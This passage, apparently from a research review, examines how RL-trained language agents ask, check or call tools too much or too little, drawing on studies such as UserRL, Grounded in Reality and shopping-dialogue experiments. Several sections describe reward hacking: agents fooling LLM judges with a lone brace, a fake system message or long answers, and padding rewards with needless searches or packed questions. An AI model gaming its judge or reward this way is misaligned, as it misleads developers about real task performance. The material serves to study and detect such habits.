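Averages can mislead on real data as well. One of their untrained agents, which asks a question only when its confidence in the leading item is below 0.6, averages 0.44 questions per dialogue. The agent trained to imitate the ideal questioner averages almost the same, 0.43. But the untrained agent asks nothing in 40% of the ambiguous dialogues and averages about 2.3 questions in the other ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 84.5%, compared with 99.0% for the imitation-trained agent.

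The average reward doesn't directly show where the agent asked its questions either. Under the rewards of the shopping experiment, it equals twice the accuracy, minus 1, minus a tenth of the average number of questions per booking, which is 0.34 for the ten bookings. Any other agent with seven right bookings and six questions would earn the same, wherever it asked them.

A reference of this kind requires listing every item the customer could mean, which is rarely possible outside a constructed test. The list can also make the test too easy. The shopping agent sees it, and for a clear request it contains only one item, so the agent can tell from the list whether to ask. Imitation training on just 150 dialogues was enough for an Ask F1 of 0.97. Hits on requests that need two or more questions are a harder test, because the agent has to track which items the replies have ruled out.

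The measurement also needs a rule for what counts as a question. For the untrained model, which writes freely, Khebour and Krishnaswamy count any reply that ends in a question mark. One such reply gave the price of a pair of jeans and offered to add them to the cart. Their rules classified it as a question about price, though the reply rested on an assumption about which jeans the customer meant. To find the model's answer, the rules take the first number in the reply that matches an item's ID, and in 48 of 927 answers on the development set that number came from inside a price. Some errors attributed to a free-writing model may therefore come from the rules used to interpret its replies.

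### Measures that need no reference

For most tasks, nobody knows how many questions are necessary. Yao and colleagues use three measures that require only a log of the agent's actions.

The user-involvement rate is the share of an agent's actions that involve the user, calculated for each trajectory and then averaged. Pass@U-k is the share of tasks solved when at most k of the agent's actions may involve the user. The exploration ratio is the number of information-seeking actions divided by the number of submissions, also averaged over trajectories.

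An agent with a low user-involvement rate can still give the user a lot to do. An agent that takes two actions and submits once has a rate of 50%. One that takes 15 actions and submits three times has a rate of 20%, though it interrupts the user three times instead of once. Adding useless tool calls would lower the rate further.

The rate is also low if the agent never submits an answer. In the hidden-function game, the untrained Qwen3-32B has a rate of 3.8% and solves 18% of the tasks. The game allows 15 turns, so any trajectory with a submission has a rate of at least 1/15, or 6.7%. For the average to be 3.8%, at least 43% of the trajectories must contain no submission.

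The user-involvement rate also depends heavily on which actions count as involving the user. Yao and colleagues count only submissions. In another of their games, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to work out what a simulated user is thinking of, and these questions count as interactions with the environment. An agent that asked 14 questions and guessed once would have a user-involvement rate of 6.7%. To detect over-asking, researchers would have to count the questions as well.

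Pass@U-k shows how much an agent depends on having its answers checked. These are the results for two agents in the hidden-function game:

| Agent | One submission | Two submissions | Until turns run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL, 4 billion parameters | 24% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 42% | 42% |

The UserRL agent solves more tasks overall, but Gemini solves far more on its first submission. More than half of the UserRL agent's successes depend on the user having rejected an earlier answer. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the UserRL agent, because training with unlimited retries gave it no incentive to make its first submission its best. It might answer more carefully if told that it had only one submission.

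For a single trajectory, the exploration ratio contains the same information as the user-involvement rate. Nine probes and three submissions, for example, give a ratio of 3 and a rate of 25%. Their averages across trajectories can differ, because a few long trajectories with one submission each can raise the average ratio a lot. The ratio is also undefined when the agent submits nothing, and it counts a repeated probe the same as a new one. To catch repetition, Yao and colleagues measure how similar an agent's queries are to one another in wording and meaning. Low similarity means the agent isn't repeating itself, but its questions can still be irrelevant.

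### Turns and length during training

Developers usually log the number of turns and the length of responses throughout training, so a change in either is often the earliest sign of a new habit. For example, the number of turns rose steeply under the recall reward of Tian and colleagues.

A falling turn count is harder to interpret. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on the easier tasks in a grid world called BabyAI. The agent became more efficient, with its average number of turns falling from 10.8 to 4.2 while its score rose from 62 to 87 out of 100. Turns also fell under the precision reward of Tian and colleagues, but that agent did badly on tasks with several steps, so only the success rate distinguishes the two cases.

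Kong and colleagues face the same difficulty in interpreting shorter interactions. When agents trained with UserRL took fewer turns and wrote shorter responses, the researchers concluded that the agents were committing too early, without enough information. When their own agent did the same on a long customer-service benchmark, they concluded that it was cutting redundant steps. Both interpretations may be right, and their agent did score higher. But the curves have the same shape in both cases, so scores and transcripts are needed to distinguish premature commitment from efficiency.

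Response length can also change in opposite directions under the same training method. With UserRL, Yao and colleagues found that responses grew much longer with only a marginal gain in score, whereas Kong and colleagues found that they became steadily shorter. Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on example conversations, and their curves cover only the hidden-function game. Kong and colleagues did no such fine-tuning, trained on a wider range of tasks, and capped each response at 1,024 tokens. Any of these differences might explain the opposite results, so a normal range for response length in one set-up may be of little use in another.

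A habit that appears late in training can lower the score after a good start. Kong and colleagues measure this drop by subtracting the final score from the best score at any earlier checkpoint. They count the run as collapsed if the final score is less than half the best. These measures detect the drop but don't identify the habit responsible.

### Changing the judge or the simulated user

If an agent has learned to do the task, its reward should largely survive a change of judge. If it has learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses, much of the reward should disappear. Here are some invented scores:

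| Agent | Judge used in training | New judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Trained agent A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Trained agent B | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.3 |

The new judge is stricter, and even the untrained agent loses a fifth of its score. Agent A loses the same share, so there is no sign that it exploited the first judge. Agent B scores highest in training but loses 70% of its score with the new judge. Without the untrained agent, we couldn't tell how much of a drop came from strictness alone. The ratio of the two scores also has to be read alongside the scores, since an agent that scores 0.01 with both judges has a perfect ratio of 1.

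Yao and colleagues call the ratio of test reward to training reward the "reward translation rate", and in the story-twist game it was 0.154 for the UserRL agent and 0.575 for their own. Both the simulated user and the judge changed between training and testing, as did the tasks. Three separate checks would show which of these changes mattered:

- Having the new judge score recorded transcripts isolates the effect of the judge.
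- Running the agent with a new simulated user and the old judge isolates the effect of the user.
- Running it on new tasks with the old user and the old judge measures ordinary overfitting.

The new judge must not share the old one's weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct solution. They submitted a single opening brace, "{", as the answer to 471 problems. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters accepted it on 63% of them, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model released in 2026, accepted it on 84.7%. If an agent had learned to submit braces to the small verifier, switching to the larger model would have raised its score. xVerify, a specialised verifier with only half a billion parameters, accepted each string they tried on at most 0.4% of the problems. Where a rule can check the answer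 directly, using it avoids weaknesses shared between language models.

Changing the simulated user can also hide exploitation. Kong and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and it scored slightly higher when they improved the user's prompt or replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1. This is reassuring, but a better simulator also makes fewer mistakes, particularly on tasks where the user has to operate tools. An agent could lose some reward because its tricks no longer worked and gain as much because the user was more reliable. Running an untrained agent with each user would help here too.

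### Checking whether reward tracks length

Some judges favour long answers, so another test is whether longer responses get higher rewards. Kong and colleagues correlate the average response length in each episode with the task reward. A strong positive correlation is a warning sign, but a long explanation can also get a higher reward because it is better. A weak correlation doesn't rule out a preference for length, because hard tasks can hide it if they lead to long responses and low rewards.

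Comparing several attempts at the same task controls for task difficulty, and GRPO already produces such groups. A more direct test is to pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and have the judge score it again. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding length.

Kong and colleagues checked their own training method in more detail. The method adds an information reward to the task reward, which measures how much a reply affects the agent's next action. It compares the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in that action given the real reply with its probability when the reply is replaced by "No information found." The information reward is the average difference in log probability. For example, if the real reply raises the probability of every token from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

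An agent might exploit the information reward by asking vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?" A long reply could change the agent's next action considerably without supplying the missing information. Kong and colleagues therefore compared targeted clarifications, which ask for a specific field the task needs, such as an order number, with generic open questions. They also tested the method without its gate, which reduces the weight of the information reward when attempts at the same task earn clearly different task rewards.

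| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted clarifications among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic open questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, at matched response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
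| Correlation of response length with information reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average turns per episode | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

With the gate, targeted clarifications earn more than generic questions. The difference is about twice as large when Kong and colleagues compare turns with similar response lengths, so length doesn't explain it. Without the gate, generic questions earn slightly more, and the agent takes more turns and writes longer responses. One would expect this pattern if the agent had begun to exploit the information reward.

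The shares among the top 10% of turns are weaker evidence than the averages. If an agent asks far more targeted questions than generic ones, targeted questions will tend to dominate any selection of its turns, and Kong and colleagues don't report how often each type occurs overall. The test also doesn't measure over-asking, because a request for the order number is a targeted clarification even if the agent could have looked the number up.

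### Finding habits that nobody has named

Each measure so far detects a particular kind of behaviour, so it can miss a habit the researchers haven't thought of. The simplest remedy is to read transcripts. The repeated guessing in the hidden-function game, for instance, is obvious in a transcript but hard to recognise from a score.

Reading thousands of transcripts is impractical, so researchers often have a language model classify them. Xi and colleagues trained agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text-based environments and used GPT-5-mini to sort the failed trajectories into eight types. In a question-answering task with a search tool, guessing or fabrication accounted for 23.8% of failures when the agent had trained on that task and 21.2% when it had trained elsewhere. Confirmation bias exceeded 10% in every setting. Xi and colleagues conclude that trained agents tend to be overconfident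 and fail to check their answers.

These percentages don't establish that training caused the overconfidence. That would require the same classification for the untrained models. The percentages are also shares of failures, so one type's share can rise just because training has eliminated another type. Xi and colleagues classified only failures, so an agent that asks three needless questions before succeeding won't be counted. Finding over-asking requires including successful trajectories.

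Labelling individual actions gives more detail than labelling whole trajectories. Kong and colleagues label each action on the customer-service benchmark as good, as meaningless or as an informative failure. Meaningless actions include ending the task early, repeating a clarification and repeating a tool call. A failed search for an order is an informative failure because the agent learns that the order isn't in the database. These labels identify some early endings and repeated questions, but a needless question that the agent asks only once can still be labelled good.

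Researchers need to check any automatic classification against human judgement. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules to recognise 14 known ways of fooling a judge, then had two people label 150 responses without seeing the rules' output. The rules agreed with the human labels on all 150. Vaguer categories, such as confirmation bias, are likely to be harder to label consistently. Once researchers have identified a new habit, they can count how often it occurs, and some write a penalty for it.

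### Predicting which loophole the agent will find

Lyu and colleagues try to identify the problem before training begins. Testing a judge can reveal many strings that it wrongly accepts, but an agent can learn to use a string only if it sometimes produces it. They therefore combine two measurements:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share the judge wrongly accepts

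With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. Exposure therefore predicts that the agent will exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. A separate rule checked the answers but didn't affect training. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. The exploitation rate of a pattern is the share of these 200 answers that use the pattern, are wrong, and fool the judge. An exploitation event begins at the first of two consecutive evaluations where this rate is at least 0.05 above its starting value.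 Suppose the rate starts at 0.01 and is then 0.07, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15. The rise to 0.07 doesn't count, because the next rate is only 0.04. The event begins at step 30, when the rate is 0.08.

The model produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that no pattern was always the most common.

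Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern that the model exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern also fooled the judge most often in only six of these runs, and was the one the model produced most often in two. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUROC of 0.974, meaning that a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The AUROC was 0.937 for the judge's error rate on the pattern and 0.847 for how often the model produced it.

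The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict whether the model would exploit it (AUROC 0.379, where 0.5 is chance). On hard problems, the model exploited a 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs, but a 93.3%-accurate judge in only one of three. A judge can grade nearly all ordinary answers correctly and still accept the few strange ones that matter in training.

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four, they blocked one pattern to imitate a developer fixing a known loophole, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four. In the other six, they included two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and all six predictions were right.

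The one wrong prediction concerned a fake system message that fooled the judge 30% of the time. The judge was already accepting 26% of the model's answers, so the message's average reward was barely higher than that of a typical response, which gave it almost no advantage. For the same reason, the model exploited judges only on hard problems, where most ordinary answers fail and one that fools the judge gets a large advantage. Exposure also predicts only the first loophole. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

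This method chooses among patterns that somebody has already listed, so it can't discover new ones. The evidence is also limited to one small model giving single answers to maths problems. Developers could adapt the method to interaction habits by measuring how often the starting agent shows a habit and how much more reward it earns when it does. If the habit is already common, as needless questions were in the untrained shopping model, whether it spreads in training would depend mainly on the difference in reward. Developers could estimate that difference by comparing attempts at the same task with and without the needless question.

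## When do agents ask, check or call tools too much?

Researchers have measured over-checking best. An agent over-checks when it gives the user one answer after another and relies on the user's verdicts to find the right one. Most of the figures come from three games in the UserRL suite, played by small agents with simulated users. There is less evidence on excess questions and tool calls, and we have to infer some of it from numbers that researchers published for other purposes.

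### Three games where wrong answers are free

Function-Gym is the game with the hidden arithmetic function of four numbers. The function can include powers. The agent can probe the function, look up the test input and submit a prediction, but it can't probe the function at the test input. A prediction has to fall within a millionth of the true value, so a close but wrong prediction earns no more than any other wrong one.

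In Telepathy-Gym, a simulated user thinks of an entity, such as a famous person, animal or landmark. The agent asks yes-or-no questions and submits guesses.

Turtle-Gym is the game with the hidden story twist. In one story, someone spends every working day cleaning up piles of excrement and is highly respected at the company. The twist is that this person is a programmer, and the piles are old, messy code. The agent can ask the simulated user questions or submit an explanation. The user answers questions with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", and a judge compares the explanation with a weighted list of points.

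| Game | Successful submission | Wrong submission |
|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | Earns 1 and ends the game | Earns 0 and uses a turn |
| Telepathy-Gym | Earns 1 and ends the game | Earns 0 and uses a turn |
| Turtle-Gym | Earns any improvement on the best score so far | Earns 0 and uses a turn |

A question or a probe earns 0 and uses a turn, just as a wrong submission does, but only a submission can earn a reward immediately. The discount of 0.8 per turn that Qian and colleagues use doesn't change this, since it applies equally to every turn.

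In Turtle-Gym, submitting an explanation can even give the agent more information than asking a question. A question gets a one-word reply, but Qian and colleagues instruct the judge to tell the agent which part of a submitted explanation is correct. An agent with three separate ideas about the story could combine them in one explanation and learn which are correct, when it might otherwise need three questions. However, the user then has to read and assess the whole explanation.

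### How often the trained agents check

Yao and colleagues used the UserRL method to train agents with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They then measured the agents' user-involvement rates, which in these games are the share of actions that are submissions.

| Agent | Function-Gym | Telepathy-Gym | Turtle-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL, 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 42.5% | 76.2% |
| UserRL, 1.7 billion | 31.9% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
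| Untrained Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.6% | 17.0% | 47.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3, 14 billion | 3.9% | 25.3% | 52.6% |
| Untrained Qwen3, 32 billion | 3.8% | 19.1% | 30.8% |

The table has no untrained model of 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, so we can't directly compare rates before and after training. Small models may submit more often even without training. But the 4-billion-parameter agent submits at a higher rate in every game than all six commercial models that Yao and colleagues tested, which range from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

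Imitation could explain some of the trained agents' high rates. Before reinforcement learning, the agents learned from example games played by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rates are 22%, 17% and 26%, far below those of the trained agents, so copying its usual behaviour would not produce a rate of 76%. However, the examples for two of the games had been filtered for quality, and successful games may be shorter, with a higher share of submissions. The comparison doesn't include the rates after imitation but before reinforcement learning, which would show whether imitation contributed.

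The 76% in Turtle-Gym may be partly due to the judge used in training, as well as to the UserRL method. Both teams tested with GPT-4o as user and judge, but Qian and colleagues trained with a 32-billion-parameter model in that role and Yao and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter one. A weaker judge may accept more bad explanations, so repeated submission would earn more reward. The 4-billion-parameter agent in the table scored 0.059 out of 1 on Turtle-Gym, while the best agent of the same size that Qian and colleagues trained scored 0.184. Qian and colleagues published their agents' scores but not their submission rates, so we can't compare the two teams' rates directly.

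The extra checking helped more in Telepathy-Gym than in Turtle-Gym. In Telepathy-Gym, the 4-billion-parameter agent identified 20 of the 41 test entities on its first submission, one more on its second, and six more before its turns ran out, for a total of 27. In Turtle-Gym, its average score was 0.042 after one submission, 0.056 after two and 0.059 at the end, even though a submission rate of 76% means about 11 submissions in a game that lasts all 15 turns.

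The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.114 in Turtle-Gym and submitted less often than the trained agent. The trained agent did worse partly because it had learned to write long answers that misled its training judge but not GPT-4o.

### From a few probes to repeated guesses

In the Function-Gym trace from Yao and colleagues, the hidden function adds the second and third inputs, squares the sum, divides by the first input and multiplies by the fourth. The agent made a few probes and gave a wrong answer, then turned to repeated guessing.

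Better probes could have revealed the function. Here is one possible set:

| Inputs | Output | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | A baseline for comparison |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | The function divides by the first input |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 8 | The function multiplies by the fourth |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 9 | The outputs 4 and 9 are the squares of 2 and 3 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | 9 | The second and third inputs play the same role |

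These five probes don't prove the formula, but they suggest it strongly, and they leave ten turns for testing it.

An agent that Yao and colleagues trained with their own method also got the same task wrong at first. It then reviewed its earlier results, revised its assumptions, tried new probes and submitted the right answer on its last turn. They chose these two traces to illustrate a contrast, so the traces don't show how often either pattern occurs. The submission rates are better evidence of that, and penalties for consecutive submissions lower them considerably.

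### High rates mean over-checking

A user-involvement rate of 76% indicates over-checking, not over-questioning, because the rate counts only submissions. Qian and colleagues, who designed the suite, describe the questions in Telepathy-Gym and Turtle-Gym as direct communication with the user. If the rate also counted these questions, almost every action in those two games would involve the user, and every agent's rate would be near 100%.

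If anything, the measured rates suggest that agents in these games ask too few questions. An agent that uses 76% of its actions on submissions has at most 24% left for questions. This shortage of questions may be why it checks too much.

The burden that a check places on a real person is also uncertain. Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people in two of the games. Their 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 in Telepathy-Gym and from 0.18 to 0.30 in Turtle-Gym. The players often treated the task as a cooperative game and offered hints, for example that an event had happened in the past but not very long ago. A wrong guess is more useful when it draws a hint like this than when it draws only a "No". But someone who has agreed to play a guessing game is likely to be more patient than a traveller who wants a flight, and the scores don't measure patience.

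### Questions after the useful ones have run out

Over-questioning is easier to see in work on medical conversations. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations between pharmacists and patients instead of a simulated user, with 1,600 for training and another 400 for testing. At each point in a conversation, a language model read the rest of it and listed the important information that the pharmacist went on to obtain. If the list was empty, the right decision was to stop asking.

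The reward has two main parts, one for deciding correctly whether to continue or stop and one for the quality of the question. A question scores 1 if it precisely targets something on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The researchers also trained models without the first part, which directly tests what happens when a reward covers only question quality.

| Reward used in training | 7-billion-parameter model stops when it should | 32-billion-parameter model stops when it should |
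|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16% | 52% |
| Question quality only | 2% | 33% |
| Question quality and stopping | 93% | 88% |

The original 7-billion-parameter model kept asking questions in 84% of the cases where the pharmacist had everything needed. Rewarding only the quality of its questions raised that to 98%. This makes sense because once nothing remains on the list, asking another question and stopping both earn 0.

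When trained with both parts of the reward, the smaller model learned to stop and seldom did so too early. When information was still missing, it correctly continued in 94% of cases, compared with 98% before training.

The pharmacists are an imperfect standard, though, and some of the questions counted as surplus here might be worth asking. Wei and colleagues note that the pharmacists tended to finish their enquiries in three to five turns, and suggest that a future reward could penalise any conversation that ends without a question about allergies, even where the pharmacist didn't ask one.

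A related risk is that a model learns to ask questions that fit almost any conversation. For example, doctors often ask about pregnancy before they choose a medicine. If pregnancy status appears on many of the lists, a model can earn reward by asking about it nearly every time, whatever the patient's symptoms. Wei and colleagues therefore try to keep such generic items off the lists.

### Several questions in one message

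An agent can also ask too much without taking extra turns, by packing several questions into one message. The quality score above encourages this. Suppose each question has a 40% chance of targeting something on the list, independently of the others, and one hit is enough for full marks. A message with one question then has a 40% chance of full marks, and a message with three has a 78% chance. But the patient then has three questions to answer, of which 1.8 on average are off target.

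A strict judge might mark down a message that packs in several questions, but the scoring rule itself doesn't deduct for misses. The reward in *Grounded in Reality* also has a term that regulates the output's format and length. A format term that penalized every question after the first in a message would remove the advantage of adding questions to raise the chance of a hit. A length penalty would be less exact, because three short questions can be shorter than one long one.

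IntentionGym, another UserRL game, penalizes packing more directly. The agent has to find out what is missing from a vague request, and it earns 1, 0.7 or 0.4 for each missing detail, depending on the detail's importance. If one message covers several details, the agent loses 0.2 for every detail after the first. Irrelevant questions don't count, so the penalty doesn't discourage asking at random. An agent loses nothing for a message with five questions if only one is relevant, but it loses 0.2 for asking two good questions together.

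Discounting can also outweigh the deduction. Suppose three details are worth 1 each and the rewards within a message add up. Without a discount, asking about them one at a time earns 3 and asking about them together earns 2.6. With a discount of 0.8 per turn, asking one at a time earns only 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, so asking about them together earns more. Qian and colleagues used IntentionGym only for testing, so none of their agents trained on this deduction. More generally, any penalty per turn, as opposed to per question, encourages an agent to fit more questions into each turn.

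Packing isn't always bad for the user. Someone booking a flight would probably prefer to give the dates and the airport in one reply. It becomes over-asking when the extra questions are worth less than the effort of answering them.

Wei and colleagues deployed a 32-billion-parameter model in a live service that asks people about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. Most agents in this field interact only with simulated users. In a four-week test on part of the service's traffic, the model obtained complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were rated good. Conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in past data from a parallel service run by people.

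These results suggest that the training carried over to real users. They are less informative about over-asking, because an agent can keep asking after it has complete information, and a customer can still buy a medicine after a tiresome interview. The purchase comparison also uses older data rather than the control group in the same test, so differences in customers, products or season might account for some of the increase.

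### Tool calls that achieve nothing

A tool call is unnecessary if the agent would have done just as well without it. The direct way to measure this is to replay the task without the call and see whether the result changes. The UserRL game experiments didn't do this, but their submission rates give some information about waste.

Some models submit nothing in many of their Function-Gym games. The share is at least 43% for the untrained Qwen3-32B, as calculated earlier, and the same calculation gives at least 42% for Qwen3-14B, 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16% for Qwen3-8B. If these agents spent all 15 turns on probes and lookups, at least the last call in each of those games was useless, because they had no turn left to use the result. But some of the games may have ended for another reason, since Yao and colleagues report that agents commonly use up their token budget by thinking for too long.

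The models that had no training on the game therefore seem to have a different problem from the UserRL agents. They keep collecting evidence, or thinking about it, and never answer, whereas the UserRL agents answer too readily and leave the checking to the user.

Sometimes the reward function gives points for tool calls. In the suite's travel game, the agent earns 0.2 for a successful search, 0.2 for a question about the traveller's preferences, 0.8 for an acceptable booking and 1 for the best booking. An agent that is ready to make its last booking could first run a search it doesn't need.

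| Scoring | Book the best option now | Search, then book it | Book an acceptable option now | Search, then book it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Discount of 0.8 per turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Without a discount, the needless search always raises the agent's total reward. With a discount, it leaves the total unchanged before the best booking and still raises it before an acceptable one. A designer might include such rewards to help an agent learn to search at all, and they may well work. But under the rewards for finishing a task discussed so far, a useless call could at best go unpunished, as it did in the recall experiment of Tian and colleagues.

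Counting repeated searches would not reliably detect this habit in the travel game. The game simulates a system error at every fifth search attempt, so an agent sometimes has good reason to repeat a search.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the overhead of surplus calls, though their agents consult one another rather than a user or a search engine. Their small module, AgentAsk, reads each message between agents and can ask a short clarifying question before the work continues. These are the results on a set of programming problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model as the module. Latency and extra cost are relative to the same system without AgentAsk, whose latency is set to 100.

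| Clarifying module | Accuracy | Latency | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.04% | 100 | 0 |
| Trained only on the final result | 79.66% | 123 | 13.2 |
| Trained on the full reward | 83.55% | 103 | 7.7 |

The full reward also depends on whether each question settles the matter and how often the module has been asking. The module trained only on the final result made the system 23% slower and improved accuracy by just 0.62 percentage points, which is small enough to be noise. This looks like a clear case of asking too much, although longer questions could explain part of the slowdown, since Lin and colleagues report the added time here and not the number of questions.

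Even the module with the full reward often had to ask again. One question was enough in 82.5% of cases where a message left out necessary information, but in only 49.5% of cases where the work had gone to an agent without the right skills. Asking more questions won't give the agent those skills, so the module may do better to send the work to another agent.

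## When do agents ask too little or submit too early?

The clearest evidence of under-asking comes from Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping dialogues, where each request needs a known number of questions. Their 7-billion-parameter agent learned by imitation to ask the right number, then stopped asking some of its second and third questions during reinforcement learning. Agents can stop calling a tool in much the same way. It is less certain that deployed coding agents submit too early. Practitioners report that they do, but most measurements show them working longer than necessary.

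### A shopping game with a known number of questions

The dialogues come from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of conversations between shoppers and an assistant about items in a scene, such as a rack of jackets. In each episode the shopper refers to an item, and the agent has to identify it. The agent sees the conversation so far and a list of items the shopper could mean, with each item's brand, price, sizes, customer rating and position. It can't see colours or patterns, so "the grey one" may fit several items on the list.

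On each turn, the agent either names an item, which ends the episode, or asks about one attribute. A scripted user replies to the question with the attribute's true value. The agent can ask at most three questions. If it repeats a question or asks one that the script can't interpret, it gets no new information and still receives the 0.1 penalty.

The list stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent has to work out which items each reply rules out. This makes second questions harder to get right than first ones.

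In one episode, a shopper asks about a grey jacket, and eight items could match. Asking about the brand leaves five, asking whether the jacket is on the left or right leaves two, and asking whether it is at the top or bottom leaves one. The imitation-trained agent asked all three questions and named the correct jacket. The agents that Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained further with GRPO and ArCHer asked only the first two, then picked the wrong jacket from the remaining two.

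The untrained model asks nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous dialogues. On the development set, 368 of its first replies counted as questions, but only six asked which item the shopper meant.

The same model does better when it is given a crude rule than when it decides for itself whether to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that its average reward was 0.684 when they told it to ask exactly one question every time, 0.584 when they told it never to ask, and 0.486 when they left the decision to the model. Under these rewards, asking an unnecessary question on every clear request loses less than guessing on every ambiguous one.

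### What reinforcement learning changed

The imitation-trained agent earned an average reward of 0.938. After one pass of reinforcement learning over the training episodes, the average was 0.926 with GRPO and 0.918 with ArCHer. This table shows how often each agent stopped after exactly the right number of questions, with GRPO and ArCHer averaged over five runs each:

| Questions needed | Test dialogues | Imitation | GRPO | ArCHer |
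|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 550 | 97.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Two | 184 | 89.1% | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Three or more | 48 | 66.7% | 35.0% | 34.2% |

Both methods made the agent slightly better at dialogues that need one question and much worse at those that need more.

For two-question dialogues, most of GRPO's decline comes from the one run that stopped asking second questions. The average and spread across runs are about what we would see if four runs scored 86% and the fifth scored 9%.

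The loss of third questions was more general. The five GRPO runs average 35.0% with a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points, so no run can have scored above 60%, and all five did worse than imitation. But this row is less reliable than the others because it covers only 48 dialogues, and in 12 of them no series of questions can identify the item.

In this version of ArCHer, the critic that estimates each message's value also determines whether the agent asks or answers. All five runs did worse than imitation on dialogues that need two or more questions, and in most of the errors, the agent answered one question too soon. ArCHer was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might have recovered some of the loss.

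GRPO may be less stable than the test results suggest. On the development set, the five runs asked no question in an average of 20% of the ambiguous dialogues, with a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points. One run that never asks and four that always ask would give exactly these figures. Yet every run asked a question in every ambiguous dialogue on the test set. Khebour and Krishnaswamy report both results for the same point in training and don't explain the difference, so one of them may contain an error.

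### How an agent can lose questions it already asks

The reward clearly favours a second question when two items are left, but the way GRPO compares rollouts can hide this preference.

Suppose four rollouts have each asked one question, and two items remain. Three rollouts ask again and answer correctly, so each earns 0.8. The fourth guesses:

| Result of the guess | Reward for guessing | Advantage for guessing | Advantage for each of the other three |
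|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1.1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

A right guess gets 0.1 more reward than asking, and a wrong guess gets 1.9 less. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which makes the guess's advantage equal in size in both cases. Since a guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, training on these groups neither discourages guessing nor encourages asking the second question, on average.

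The reward has more influence when guesses are more common. If two of the four rollouts guess, one may be right and the other wrong, and their advantages are then +0.66 and −1.73, so training discourages guessing overall. If all four guess, no rollout contains a second question and there is nothing to reinforce. GRPO therefore does least to protect the second question when the agent almost always asks it, and does little to restore it when the agent almost never does. (With three or more items left, a guess is usually wrong, so training discourages even a rare one.)

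This explains the weak protection, but something else must push the agent towards guessing. One possible cause is that training dialogues that need exactly one question outnumber those that need several by about five to two. The agent may therefore learn to answer after one question, even when it needs to ask more. Khebour and Krishnaswamy didn't test this.

Asking later questions was also the last skill the agent learned. After imitating 150 dialogues, it had learned when to ask a first question, but its accuracy on dialogues needing two or more questions was only 33%. Training on all the real dialogues raised this to 71%, and adding synthetic dialogues with more questions raised it to 88%.

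Chance may have played a large part too. The 11,035 training episodes produced only 38 to 66 optimizer steps under GRPO, presumably because the agent was already so accurate that most groups had four equal rewards and gave no update. With so few steps, a handful of lucky guesses could change the agent's behaviour. Khebour and Krishnaswamy penalised drift from the imitation-trained agent, but evidently not enough to prevent this. A separate model that they trained only to choose between asking and answering largely kept the later questions.

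### When raters see only one reply

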